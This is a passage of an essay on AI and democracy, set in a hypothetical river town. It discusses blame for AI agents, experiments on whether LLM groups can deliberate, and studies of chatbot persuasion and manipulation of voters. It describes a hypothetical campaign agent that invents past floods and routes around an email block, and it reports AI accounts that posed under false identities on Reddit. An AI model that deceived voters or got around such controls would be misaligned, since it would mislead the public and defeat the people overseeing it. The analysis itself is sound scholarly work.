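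But the longer version could mislead readers in a different way. Naming only people's decisions suggests that one of those people chose to lie about the floods, when perhaps nobody did. The group told the AI agent to win the vote, and the agent may have found that residents replied more warmly to letters that mentioned past floods on their own street. An investigator would not discover this by interviewing only the people involved. She would also need to read the agent's records and run it again to see whether it invented more floods. Similarly, Deep Blue's engineers deserve credit for the machine, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov, so an account that mentioned only them would not explain how he lost.

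It may not always be possible to identify who is responsible for an AI agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner could die while the agent keeps running, or could hide behind anonymous shell companies. The paper also warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force. When several parties are named, each can blame the others.

### Causes and agents

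AI can threaten democracy without being an agent, just as a flood can threaten a town. "Threaten" can mean either to announce that one will do harm or to be likely to cause it, and the claim that AI threatens democracy requires only the second meaning.

An agent differs from a mere cause because it adjusts what it does to reach a goal. Floodwater may flow around the end of the barrier if the ground there is lower, but it will never run uphill first to get there. If the council blocked emails from the campaign group's AI agent, the agent might spend a day finding out how to send letters through a printing company. That detour delays the campaign and makes sense only as a way to reach the goal. Moral responsibility requires more than this, which is why Dai separates it from causal responsibility.

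These differences are easy to miss because English lets almost anything be the subject of an active verb, a position that usually suggests will and awareness. Petersen and Almor describe earlier experiments in which people read either that a Mrs Smith toppled a candle and set fire to a tablecloth, or that the candle toppled and the tablecloth caught fire. Readers of the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more, although both versions described the same accident. In other experiments, describing radon gas or obesity as an agent made people hold it more responsible.

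The critics therefore have a reason to choose verbs carefully. Evidence that AI causes harm to democracy is enough to support "AI harms democracy," but not "AI wants to control voters," which attributes a desire to AI and needs separate evidence. Avoiding every active verb would still be a mistake, because "the AI agent sent the letters" is accurate.

### Employers and employees

Calling something an agent doesn't excuse the people behind it. If the campaign group paid a student to write the letters and she invented the floods, residents could blame both her and the group for failing to check her work. Similarly, under the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for what an employee does at work. Timaite and Castelle side with legal scholars who think this doctrine could also cover AI agents.

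The comparison weakens the evasion argument because it shows that one party's agency does not remove another's responsibility. The student can bear part of the blame because she can apologise, lose her job or pay something towards the damage. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so the danger is that if people assign it 40 per cent of the blame and reduce the group's share to match, nobody answers for that 40 per cent. This is a simple form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

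*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It gives the example of people discussing a self-driving car's poor judgment after an accident instead of the decisions of its developers or operators. A company could try this even if its AI is compared to an employee. Employers usually aren't responsible for what employees do for their own purposes after work, and the company might claim that its AI agent had likewise gone beyond its task. The best reply, whether or not the system is an agent, is that the company chose how much freedom to give it and profited from that freedom.

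### "It is only a tool"

People can avoid responsibility just as easily by denying that AI is an agent. If an LLM is only a tool, its developer can say that the campaign group misused it, just as a knife maker can say that an attacker misused a knife. The amplifier view makes this easy because it focuses on the good and bad actors who use the technology rather than the company that sells it to both.

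*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* explains that people typically hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible, but sometimes blame the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. A drill that bursts in someone's hand has clearly departed from its specification. It is much harder to tell when an LLM has, because nobody could specify in advance what it should write to each of 4,000 households. Treating an LLM like a drill therefore tends to favour the manufacturer.

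The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how people might assign blame when AI causes harm. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories in which generative AI had accidentally caused harm, such as a scam with a fake kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. About 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI to some extent. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

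In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates leakage, some of that blame "leaked" to the victim or the user instead of passing to the company. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for the excessive responsibility that falls on the human operator nearest to an automated system, such as the official who followed the fraud score.

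Some of this shift in blame to users and victims may be arithmetic. Suppose a juror assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the company, 20 to the user, 10 to the victim and 20 to the AI. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, they become 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent. The user and the victim together gain 7.5 points, although she thinks no worse of either. Still, the result counts against the hope that people will blame companies as soon as they stop blaming machines. The jurors had just learned what the critics want people to understand, that AI cannot bear fault, and some responded by blaming the victim.

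### What depends on the system

Companies have an incentive to call the same product an agent when they sell it and a tool when someone sues them. The critics are right to ask who gains from each description. But a description can be true even if someone profits from it, just as a river may flood even if a construction company profits from the prediction.

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* defines AI agents by what they can do, which doesn't depend on whom people blame, what makers call their systems or how they talk about the future. The council could find out what the letter-writing agent can do by testing it in a simulated town, blocking its emails and recording what it tries next.

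The result would matter for responsibility as well as safety. A ban on automated email may be enough if the agent stops when its emails fail, but the council needs a way to shut the agent down if it looks for a printer and invents floods because they get better replies. In the second case, the campaign group would also bear more responsibility if it knew about the test, because it would have left the agent unattended knowing that the agent might find its own way to win.

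## Can language models deliberate about political questions?

The council of the river town can test an AI agent by blocking its emails and watching what it does. Testing whether AI systems can deliberate is harder, because political questions have no answer key. Suppose the council asks five language models to discuss the flood barrier and publishes their joint report. Residents can judge each argument for themselves, but it is less clear whether the conclusion deserves extra weight because five models discussed it, as it might if five neighbours had.

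### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index

Deliberation can be good even if people still disagree at the end. Many political scientists look for meta-consensus instead, which is a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. The farmer and the tenant can vote on opposite sides and still have meta-consensus if both accept that the barrier would protect her street and flood his field, and each can see how the other's vote follows from the other's priorities.

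In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure this. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their policy rankings do. A correlation of 1 means that the two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. If the pair share an understanding of the issue, the two correlations should be about equal, since people who disagree a lot about the statements should also disagree a lot about the policies.

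The index adds up the differences between the two correlations over all pairs:

DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × (sum of the absolute differences)

Suppose a tenant, a shopkeeper and a farmer take the survey. Three people make three pairs:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and shopkeeper | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tenant and farmer | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
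| Shopkeeper and farmer | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so the index is 1 − (2/3)(0.6) = 0.6. The tenant and the farmer disagree about nearly everything, but they lower the score less than the shopkeeper and the farmer do, because their disagreement about policies more closely matches their disagreement about the considerations.

Twelve Australians on a citizens' jury discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. At first they agreed much more about the considerations than about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. The index rose from −0.07 to 0.49 during the jury's work, and it rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers studied.

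Five copies of the same person would score a perfect 1 on the index without any discussion, because both correlations would be 1 for every pair. A high score is therefore impressive only if the participants started out with different views, which matters when the participants are machines.

### Five models in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner used the index to test groups of five LLM agents. Each agent was just a language model that read the discussion so far and added to it, which made it much simpler than the agent that writes letters for the campaign group. The groups discussed twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Each discussion had two rounds, and the agents spoke in random order.

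Nine of the eleven model configurations used a single model for all five agents, and the other two mixed models from different developers. Some groups received only a brief instruction to deliberate, while others received detailed instructions to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. In a control condition, the agents repeated the survey without a discussion. Five repetitions of each combination gave 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

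Flechtner compared these groups with people. The figures for the index and for diversity come from the groups with detailed instructions:

| Measure | LLM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in the DRI | +0.029 | +0.099 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

Software trained to rate discussions scored them on qualities such as justification, respect and engagement with other speakers. The agents scored about as well as people, but they gained less than a third as much on the index. By the formula, the average difference within a pair shrank by about 0.015 for the agents and 0.05 for people.

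The gains also depended on the topic. The largest, about 0.24, came from the Fremantle bridge, a concrete local question. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, which are more ethically contested. Flechtner concludes that LLM deliberation works worst where people most need deliberation. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only twelve topics. The average LLM gain is also uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076 and so includes zero. The interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196.

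The lack of diversity is much clearer. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers, and the LLM groups started at about a third of the human figure. Mixing models from different developers raised the average distance only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the agents acknowledged one another and worked out elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

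Human groups became less diverse as they talked, while LLM groups became slightly more diverse. Flechtner overstates this by calling it a reversal of the human pattern. The increase was only 4 per cent, and agents that nearly agree at the start have little room to converge.

### Giving the agents different views

The agents might have been so alike because they all received the same instructions. Flechtner examined this in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, using two models. For each topic, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their survey answers, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent one of these descriptions as a persona. Diversity before the discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. It overshot partly because every cluster got one seat regardless of its size, and two of the fifteen clusters contained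 a single person.

The personas did not improve the index, which fell by 0.058, a change that could be due to chance. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement had risen by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on policies. Among the agents with personas, agreement rose by 0.066 on considerations but did not change on policies. Flechtner infers that LLMs tend to adjust their considerations to fit the policies they prefer, whereas people do the opposite.

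A simpler explanation may be that an agent kept its policy ranking because it was following its instructions. These required each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", and the persona had to state which policies it would support. Each persona was built around only five considerations, so the agent had more freedom to change its views on the others.

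### Limits of the comparison

Low diversity is a good reason not to replace a citizens' assembly with five similar models, but it is little evidence of what any one of them understands. Five copies of the town's hydrologist would also start out alike and learn little from one another, but that would not mean hydrologists can't reason. The experiment also does not show what a single model would contribute to a discussion among people.

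Flechtner also cites Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared the survey answers of 54 models with those of people who had deliberated. The people scored 0.34 on average and the models 0.18, although more than half of the models did about as well as the people. These scores measure how well a model's answers fit a human pattern, not how well the model understands.

Flechtner treats discussion quality, gains on the index and diversity as necessary conditions for deliberation. A group that meets all three might still only be imitating people who deliberate.

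The human assemblies also had the advantage of receiving balanced information, which Niemeyer and colleagues say can raise the index somewhat by itself. The agents could draw only on their training and two rounds of each other's remarks.

### Do the agents influence one another?

Agents can change their positions during a discussion even when the discussion doesn't cause the change. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six models, including the newer GPT-6 Sol. They had groups of six agents, three on each side of a South Korean policy question, debate for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides.

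The researchers then repeated the exercise but showed each agent only its own earlier remarks. For five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the first exercise. Seeing the others' remarks made some difference, mostly on the one question that had divided the simulated citizens from the start.

Agents changed sides much less often when a single line reminded them of their starting position. This may help explain the small effects in Flechtner's study, because the second survey showed each agent its earlier answers before asking for updated ones.

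Jang and colleagues also found that polite, well-argued discussion is poor evidence that agents are open to changing their minds. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality.

Agents do converge if they have something to disagree about. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents given different facts and opposing positions moved towards consensus, unlike Flechtner's agents, but dropped facts that mattered to the issue. Groups using GPT-4.1, an old model, lost up to 72 per cent of these facts over three rounds, compared with at most 38 per cent for Gemini 3 and 30 per cent for Qwen 3.5. A fact counted as lost if no agent mentioned it in the last round, although people also stop repeating what everyone has heard.

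Jang and colleagues tested whether discussions between LLM agents could be a cheap way to predict what people would decide. They based the agents on the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two South Korean nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. During the debates, however, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest using LLM discussions to find arguments rather than to predict opinion.

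### The Habermas Machine

People can also deliberate themselves and give AI a smaller role. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher, helps small groups find common ground. Each member writes a short opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winner or a few top candidates. The members rank what they see and criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

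In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, finding them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the system gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight after it processed the criticisms.

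Flechtner objects that a popular statement need not reflect any shared reasoning. Almost everyone in the river town could endorse "the town should protect all its residents at a reasonable cost" without understanding the farmer's objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe the related criticism that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Measuring the DRI before and after a session would show whether participants had come to understand one another or had only found wording they could all accept.

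Flechtner also lists the Habermas Machine among systems built on the assumption that LLMs can integrate different perspectives by themselves. That seems too strong, because the participants write the opinions, reject wording that misrepresents them and choose between the drafts. The system can therefore be useful even if it cannot deliberate.

Later results with live discussion were less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. An LLM facilitator did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The discussions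 lasted only five minutes and used small, fast models, so longer sessions with better models might go differently.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should summarise, translate and moderate but leave the judgments to people. The charity experiment suggests that this division is hard to maintain, because a facilitator can affect the decision without taking a side.

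### Agents that speak for absent people

A more ambitious proposal is to have an AI agent argue on behalf of an absent person, rather than only vote for her. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents do this. The agents sometimes interview their users about a topic and sometimes use what they already have on file. Opinions written from the file resembled one another more than those based on an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's own tendencies fill the gaps in the agent's information about its user.

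Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea in a preregistered experiment with 746 Americans. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI policy priorities in three ways, each on a different topic. In one process, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

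On a ten-point scale, participants rated taking part themselves 7.6, being represented by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure matches their satisfaction questionnaire, but the same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the direct comparison between the three processes. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." They rated representation about as fair as taking part themselves.

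These ratings don't show that the agents reasoned well together. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents representing invented people drafted written policies and agreed at the first opportunity every time. The researchers switched to budgets because one priority can gain money only if another loses it. The main study also didn't compare the agents with a discussion among people, and participants split evenly when asked which they would prefer.

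Another 5,947 discussions, again with invented people, revealed a problem for political equality. Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures had more influence on the budget. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. If the river town used this system, the farmer could lose influence over the barrier because the tenant had written better instructions or because the tenant's agent spoke after his. Someone with a procedural account of legitimacy should object to that even if the discussion were excellent.

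### Implications for the dispute about agency

Marchal and colleagues can accept all these results and still call AI systems epistemic agents. Their definition requires a system to pursue epistemic goals and change what others believe, not to deliberate well. They could add that the failures are behavioural and that better training might correct them. Flechtner did not test models trained specifically to deliberate. But a courteous, well-argued transcript is not enough to show that a system has weighed the other side's reasons.

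The results also fit Pritchard's view that chatbots imitate thinking without doing it, since the agents resembled people more in the manner of their discussion than in its effects. But the results don't establish that view, because real reasoners with very similar opinions would produce much the same pattern. They also don't affect the argument that a chatbot cannot vouch for what it says, because a group of models could score perfectly on the index without any member being answerable for the report.

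Flechtner concludes that people may use LLMs as tools that summarise, translate or suggest neglected considerations, but should not give their output the weight of positions reached through deliberation. Residents reading the council's report should therefore judge its arguments separately from the number of agents that endorsed them. If the agents point out that the barrier could trap rainwater on the town's side, residents should have an engineer look into it. Support for the barrier from all five agents should count for little more than support from one, because they probably leaned the same way before the discussion began and might have reached the same conclusion without it.

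## Does AI persuade or manipulate voters?

A system that deliberates badly can still be good at changing minds. The campaign group in the river town needs an AI agent that wins residents over, not one that weighs the farmer's objection to the flood barrier. Whether the agent wrongs residents depends largely on its methods. It persuades a resident if it gives her reasons she can inspect and reject, and manipulates her if it bypasses her reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, for example by deceiving her. Simon (2026) draws much the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* and adds that people often confuse the two.

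Experiments rarely separate persuasion from manipulation. Researchers typically tell a chatbot to change people's minds, then measure how far their opinions move. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a system with such instructions will probably mix rational and manipulative means. A large shift is therefore evidence that the chatbot influenced people, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded or manipulated them.

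### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that manipulating people means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting their vulnerabilities. If the campaign group's agent writes to the tenant as "Anna from Mill Street", the tenant can't take into account that a construction company is paying for Anna's opinions. This definition explains why people feel "played" when they find out. But some manipulation is open. A father who tells his daughter not to bother visiting, since he is used to sitting alone in the dark, hides nothing from her and may still be manipulating her.

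Robert Noggle defines manipulation in terms of faulty reasoning and feeling instead of secrecy. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. Frightening residents about a flood is not manipulative if the flood is likely and the agent's users believe it is, because fear is then warranted. Waiting for a night of heavy rain so that residents will overestimate the danger is manipulative. It is hard to say what counts as falling short. For instance, trusting a neighbour's word is usually sensible, even though liars rely on that trust.

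Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they want to have an effect but don't care whether their audience ends up with good reasons. This resembles Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker is indifferent to truth rather than to reasons. Suppose the agent sends a fact about flooding only because residents who received it were more likely to agree, and would have sent horoscopes if those had worked better. On Klenk's account, it manipulates residents even though the fact is true and relevant. Critics can object that this account seems to make barristers manipulators, since they argue for whoever hires them. Klenk could reply that a barrister may still choose her arguments because they give the jury good reasons.

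Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires an intention to influence someone covertly, and Noggle thinks it requires an intention to lead someone astray. If AI systems have no intentions, they can't manipulate anyone on either account, although people can use them to do so. Klenk's account requires only that the influence has an aim and isn't shaped by concern for the audience's reasons. An AI system with the middle level of agency, which pursues a goal, could meet that requirement. Dropping the intention from Noggle's account and counting every influence that works through a weakness would be too broad, because a ballot paper would then count as manipulating voters whenever some of them ticked the first name out of laziness.

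Which account of manipulation we choose matters most when nobody meant to deceive. Suppose the letter-writing agent invented the past floods without anyone asking it to or knowing that it had. If the agent has no intentions, accounts that require intent imply that nobody manipulated the residents. That seems a poor description of people who voted for a barrier because of floods that never happened. Coeckelbergh's example, in which a politician targets Claire, doesn't raise this problem because the politician has the required intent.

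### Chatbots against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison between AI and skilled people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

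Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled human opponents from three groups. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and could prepare for three weeks. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

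| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

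The remaining experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound reveal much about real donations.

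AI can also move people to political action, but perhaps not the same people whose attitudes it changes, or by the same means. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that makes residents like the barrier more might do little to get them to vote.

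Most of the change in attitudes also wears off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the institute's researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

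Earlier research did not find that AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically nothing, but the results varied widely. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The meta-analysis can't confirm that newer models and longer exchanges explain why AI is now more persuasive, though this is plausible. No single factor had a significant effect. The AI model, the format and the subject together explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies, but a statistical model with several factors can easily fit 12 results by chance.

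### Voters and real candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested both with about 6,500 people. During the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland, participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. They rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

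American participants moved about 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, while Canadians and Poles moved about 10. Roughly a third of the American effect remained about six weeks later. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans had firmer opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than Canadians and Poles had of their candidates, but a comparison of three countries can't establish that.

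In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts measure about psychedelic drugs, a chatbot that favoured the measure moved the measure's strongest opponents by almost 15 points. Part of that shift may be an artefact, because people at the bottom of a scale can only move up. Still, a local vote on a flood barrier is probably more like this measure than a contest between Trump and Harris, since few residents will have made up their minds years in advance.

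### Reasons, false claims and volume

Messages based on personal data don't seem to persuade voters much better than general ones, which suggests that chatbots don't work mainly by finding each voter's weak spot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to change minds increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personalisation and larger models mattered less. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more effective than a generic one. These results weaken the case that a campaign with enough data could control voters one by one, a familiar fear since Cambridge Analytica.

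Information made much more difference than personalisation. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. Removing personalisation had no significant effect. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation. They then made the AI's replies as short and slow as the coached debaters', at about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. But across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, those that made more claims also changed more minds.

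Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the effects in the two 2025 studies more to fact-based claims than to psychological manipulation. That is a fair summary of what the chatbots wrote, but it doesn't show whether they gave readers good reasons.

Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But Lin and colleagues found that accuracy didn't predict a chatbot's effect in either direction, and in the comparison with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. It more likely happened because a model pushed to produce more and more claims runs out of accurate ones.

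Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. To check 37 claims in 14 minutes, a resident would have to check one every 23 seconds. Persuasion requires that she be able to inspect the reasons she is given. She could inspect any one of them, but she wouldn't have time to inspect them all.

David Rand, a senior author on both 2025 studies, said that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to AIhub. In an exchange from the Nature study that The Spokesman-Review describes, a pro-Trump chatbot cited tax cuts and deregulation as evidence of Trump's reliability, regardless of what those policies had achieved. The voter, who leaned towards Harris, conceded that they should have been more open-minded about Trump. Another chatbot made a Trump supporter waver by defending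 Harris's trustworthiness. Both chatbots gave reasons, but the researchers had decided in advance which candidate each would support.

On Klenk's account, that is grounds for suspicion, but the same suspicion applies to the champion debaters, who chose the proposals they expected to argue most effectively and earned a bonus for every point of opinion they moved. If arguing for an assigned side is enough to make the chatbots manipulative, then the debaters and much ordinary campaigning are manipulative too.

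A more specific reason to suspect manipulation is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in convincing something that couldn't really hold an opinion.

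This could also have affected the comparison with experts, because a 300-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that no human wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to object. If so, part of the AI's success came from lowered resistance rather than better reasons. But psychologists would expect opinions formed this way to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

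Deception is easier to identify in an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran secretly on Reddit, in a forum where people invite others to change their views. According to Linch, AI accounts there posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They did better than about 98 per cent of human users. This hidden influence exploited readers' reasonable trust in first-hand experience, so it counts as manipulation on any of the accounts of manipulation. It is unclear how much the false identities helped, since the honest chatbots in other experiments were also effective.

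### From the laboratory to the campaign

Unlike voters, participants in experiments have agreed to read what a chatbot writes, usually for money. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than changing their mind in a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument and adds that people who volunteer for such a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

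Campaigns in the United States have now tried chatbots on a large scale. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 (about 0.9 per cent) replied. Taylor won easily, but the chatbot can hardly have been the reason, since so few voters replied.

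Other campaigns had similar experiences. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*). One campaign in the November 2026 midterms reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, and Tadepalli notes that only 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The conversations in the experiments were far shorter, so the voters who stayed that long may have been unusually interested or already on the campaign's side.

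The cost of reaching people also limits what campaigns can gain from cheap AI conversations. Simon cites an estimate that AI can win over a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of contact, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than AI's ability to talk to thousands of people at once might suggest.

Voters may also discount what a campaign's chatbot tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A chatbot that discloses which candidate it supports gives voters such a reason, so campaigns have an incentive to hide their connection to it. Hiding that connection would make the chatbot manipulative.

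Most of the AI spending in the midterms went on advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the cost of AI-made ads at $137 million by mid-October. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that about 90 per cent of the ads came from groups on the Republican side. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had helped make them. The lack of a notice does little harm if a video shows an artificial river instead of a real one, but it seriously misleads viewers if the video shows a candidate giving a speech that never took place.

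Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. Tadepalli goes further, treating the result as evidence against AI's influence. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

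This argument rules out only a very large effect. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, and polls can miss in one direction for many reasons. The ads were also mostly videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections as the technology in the experiments could. The low response rates are better evidence because they directly measure attention, which experimenters pay participants to give.

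### A calculation for the river town

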